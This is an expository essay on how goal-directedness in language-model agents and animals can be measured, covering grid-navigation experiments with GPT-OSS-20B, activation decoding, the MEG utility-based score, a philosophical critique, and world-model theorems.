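A language model can take on a new goal whenever someone types one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. At each step, the model received a text map and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The map showed the model's position as "A", the goal as "G" and walls as "#". The model wrote out some reasoning and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

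The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which came in five sizes and ranged from no obstacles to a full maze. It chose a best possible move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% on 15 × 15 grids. It always did so when there were no obstacles, but only 67% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as usually moving right.

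In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. The instructions explained that it must go to the key and then to the door, so this is limited evidence that it can find new means to a goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few bad moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. The emphasis on keys and doors in the instructions could also have encouraged this behaviour.

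### A blurred map

The researchers then trained decoders to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it started reasoning. Given these activations and a cell's coordinates, each decoder labelled the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. According to Arghal and colleagues' poster, a non-linear decoder labelled between 69% and 75% of cells correctly, depending on grid size, while a linear one labelled 20% to 39% correctly.

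The decoded maps were blurred. The non-linear decoder labelled the true goal cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, but it also labelled many neighbouring cells "goal". In the largest grids, only about 7% of the cells it labelled "goal" were the goal. The single most likely cell for the goal or the agent was the correct one about 80% of the time in the smallest grids and 20% to 40% of the time in the largest. On average, it was less than two steps from the correct cell.

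Arghal and colleagues take the gap between the decoders to suggest that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly. But the design of the linear decoder could explain the gap. It gives each label *c* a score for the cell at (*x*, *y*) and picks the label with the highest score:

$$s_c(x,y)=w_c\cdot a+u_c\,x+v_c\,y+b_c$$

Here *a* stands for the model's activations, and training fixes the other letters. Moving one cell to the right changes the score for "goal" by *u*, whatever the activations are. The activations can raise or lower that score equally in every cell, but they can't change which cell scores highest. Such a decoder would draw poor maps even if the model stored the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible way. A fairer test would train a linear decoder to predict the coordinates from the activations.

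After the model had reasoned, the non-linear decoder's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and it became worse at finding both the agent and the goal. Another decoder, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, but it predicted runs of five or more moves better before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next action. However, they read the activations at only three positions in the text, so the map may still have been available elsewhere. The model could also look back at the grid itself.

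### Errors that fit the map

A bad move on the real grid might be a good one on the grid as the model represents it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were best moves on the decoded map, ranging from 37% in full mazes to 88% in grids with few obstacles. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

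There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so many mistakes would look sensible even on a map with the goal in a random place. To judge the 57.9%, we would need to know how many mistakes look sensible on such random maps. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Averaged over the five sizes, 87% of moves were best on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. If the decoded map accurately showed the model's beliefs, we would expect the opposite.

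Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map does worse because choosing a single cell for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted the moves better than the true grid did. But allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as right.

### Changing the model's activations

The researchers also copied activations from the model's run on one 7 × 7 grid into its run on another. The two grids in each pair differed in where the agent or the goal was, and had no best move in common. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once changed the move if the researchers copied the activations for the text of the grid or those just before the answer. In a control test, where both grids had the same best move, the model still chose that move in all 144 cases.

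These results do not show that the model uses the decoded map. Copying every layer for the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is close to copying the answer. The single-layer edits were a more specific test but had no effect. The map might be spread over many layers, so that the unedited layers outweighed the edited one, or the decoded signal might be a by-product. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open problem.

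*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested the same model on a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a door. The team interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. The probability it gave to the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 at first to 0.92 by the last quarter of the reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. When the reasoning text included a stated decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

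When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning text from another decision, it chose the move that text supported. They could decode the model's beliefs from its activations, but editing those activations gave them little control over its moves. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and went that way anyway.

### Where the language model's goal is

Even if the model uses its map, the label "goal" on the decoded map means only "the square marked G". A model asked only to describe the grid might encode the position of G just as well. The decoding therefore shows that the model represents where G is, but not necessarily that it represents reaching G as a goal.

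At every step, the prompt included the instruction to reach G. The model had no record of its earlier moves. It kept heading for the same square because the experimenters supplied the instruction each time, like the animal that returns to a water bowl because it left its scent there. Within a single step, the reasoning text does carry information forward, and changing that text changes the action. Whether this makes the text an internal state depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent.

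The G was also always visible, so these grids could not show whether anything in the model can represent an outcome that isn't present. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model backtracked needlessly and almost never reasoned about its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, had similar trouble, though newer models may do better.

A better test for a goal would be to mark two squares, X and Y, and change only the instruction about which one to reach. If the instruction came before the grid and a decoder could tell the two cases apart from the model's activations at the grid's text, those activations would contain more than the map. If editing them sent the model to the other square by a sensible route, that would be strong evidence that the model represents a goal.

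### Scoring behaviour against a utility

Another approach measures goal-directedness from behaviour alone. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system where this helps us predict what it does. Its measure is how much better we can predict the system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain utility function, which scores how good each outcome is, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

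For this we need to know how a system that pursued the utility would behave if it were less than perfect. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random behaviour that still achieves a given average utility. For a single choice among *n* options, this means choosing option *d*, which has utility *U*(*d*), with probability

$$p_\beta(d)=\frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

When *β* is 0 every option is equally likely, and as *β* increases the better options become more likely. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever *β* predicts the real choices best:

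$$\text{MEG}=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(d)-\ln\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

In their main example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best *β* is ln 2, because then *e*^β is 2 and the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2/(2 + ½), or 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is

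$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$$

A random guess would score ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so would one that always ran away from it. A mouse that moved at random would have a MEG of 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept the high score for avoidance because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent approach, and they note that one could give it a negative sign instead.

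MEG depends heavily on what the observer chooses to look at. Any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score if the observer counts the system's own actions as its goal. If the observer overlooks the outcome that matters to the system, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG also has trouble with goals that change. The animal that took water ten times and then food ten times would score 0 whether the utility was for getting water or for getting food, since it chose each half the time. It would score highly only if the observer let the utility depend on something that changed halfway through, such as the animal's thirst.

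In one simulation, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching any of several neighbouring squares. It always went to the nearest ones, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one they had set. The two thermostats would get the same score, whatever was inside them. MacDermott and colleagues regard the score as evidence about goal-directedness and think that examining a system's mechanism could eventually provide better evidence.

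### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, whether it uses behaviour or internal states. On this view, a score only shows how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard first consider a maze with no cheese. Every path is then as good as any other, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering about, and MEG gives both a score of 0. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. But a score of 0 means only that this maze provides no evidence, and an experimenter can get some by putting the cheese back. Examining the network's internal states can also help. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from some of their mazes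 and could still steer the network by changing its cheese-tracking activations. A realist would expect this, because a state that represents cheese can be present in a maze without any.

In a related example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the score depends on how we set up the problem. But if both directions have the same utility, the formula predicts random choice at every *β*, so the score is 0 again.

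Their harder question is how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? We can answer some of these questions by separating outcomes that usually occur together. In the maze network's training, reaching the cheese always meant reaching the corner, and moving the cheese showed that the network tended to move toward both. Devaluation similarly separated sugar pellets from grain pellets. But we can always ask about finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and some of those questions may have no answer, because nothing in a mouse distinguishes one brand of mozzarella from another. That would make the mouse's goal less specific than our descriptions of it, but the mouse could still have a goal, just as a mountain can exist without an exact edge.

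Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that with two mice, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become impractical. They grant that a phenomenon that is hard to measure may still exist.

Decoders also depend on assumptions, because someone has to choose the labels and provide examples of systems that have the goal. Different systems may also realise the same goal in different ways. To show the difficulty, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

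This conclusion is too strong. A network's weights determine everything it does, so we could normally find out which task it had learned by running it on examples of both. If so, the information was in the weights and the classifier failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the classifier may be at fault, though a second kind also failed. Sorting data points is also a weak example of a goal, since these networks don't act on anything. The experiment does show that we can't expect one decoder to work on every system. For a single system, we can intervene to test whether the decoder's labels correspond to anything the system uses, as was done for the Sokoban plans.

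Their best point about internal states is that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might search for something yellow without representing cheese, even though it always finds cheese. Shea's account of content already allows for this, so the point doesn't count against realism.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They are right that a MEG score depends on which utility and variables the observer chooses. But once the observer has chosen them, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, and anyone who does the calculation will get 0.19.

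### What a competent agent must know

In some cases we can prove that an agent's behaviour contains information about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define an agent as a function that takes the history so far, *h*, and a goal, *ψ*, and returns an action:

$$\pi:(h,\psi)\mapsto a$$

A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation will lead to a given result. According to the theorem, if an agent is good enough at achieving enough goals, anyone who can query it can recover a world model from its choices.

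Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time. We offer an agent a choice between two goals for 100 pushes: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If *k* is 10, a competent agent will choose "more than *k*", and if *k* is 50 it will choose "at most *k*". A perfect agent will switch when *k* reaches 30, so we can learn that the door opens about 30% of the time without looking inside the agent or pushing the door.

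If the agent can handle sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction *δ* below the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* = 101 and about 0.007 when *n* = 10,001. In simulations, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

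The original proof assumed that the agent could observe everything relevant and never chose at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions, though the guarantee for agents that choose at random is weaker. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents competent at far fewer goals than the first proof required.

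The theorem bears on Rodney Brooks's claim that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world. But it does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. A robot like Herbert, which went from one reaction to the next, may be closer to this kind of agent. Richens and colleagues also point out that their result shows only that the information is in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

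The agent receives its goal, *ψ*, as an input. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of calculation. Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out how to act, and inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour and a world model to work out the goal. Their theorem uses behaviour and a goal to work out the world model. Cifuentes's version also gives the agent its goal from outside. So neither theorem shows that a competent agent produces its own goals, or even that it keeps the one it is given. GPT-OSS-20B also received its goal afresh at every step.

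An input to one part of a system may come from another part of the same system. The fly's PFL3 neurons resemble the agents in the theorem, but their goal signal comes from FC2 neurons in the same brain. To find out whether an agent has goals of its own, we have to look at what supplies the input. The theorem cannot help with that because it takes the input as given.

### Goals as models

Both MEG and inverse reinforcement learning represent a goal as a utility. Ngo (2026), in *On Goal-Models*, suggests instead thinking of an agent's goal as similar to its model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow", because they give a number to every possible world but usually depend on a few simple features, and goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts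 of a cathedral should fit together, but be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral would be than another. The architect can still keep moving towards the ideal, just as a guided rocket can correct its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss.

Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because it is unclear what a world model is. He also offers no test for finding a goal-model inside an agent. One attraction of the proposal is that if a goal and a belief have the same form, an agent can compare them directly and reduce the difference, as the fly's steering circuit does for a single angle.
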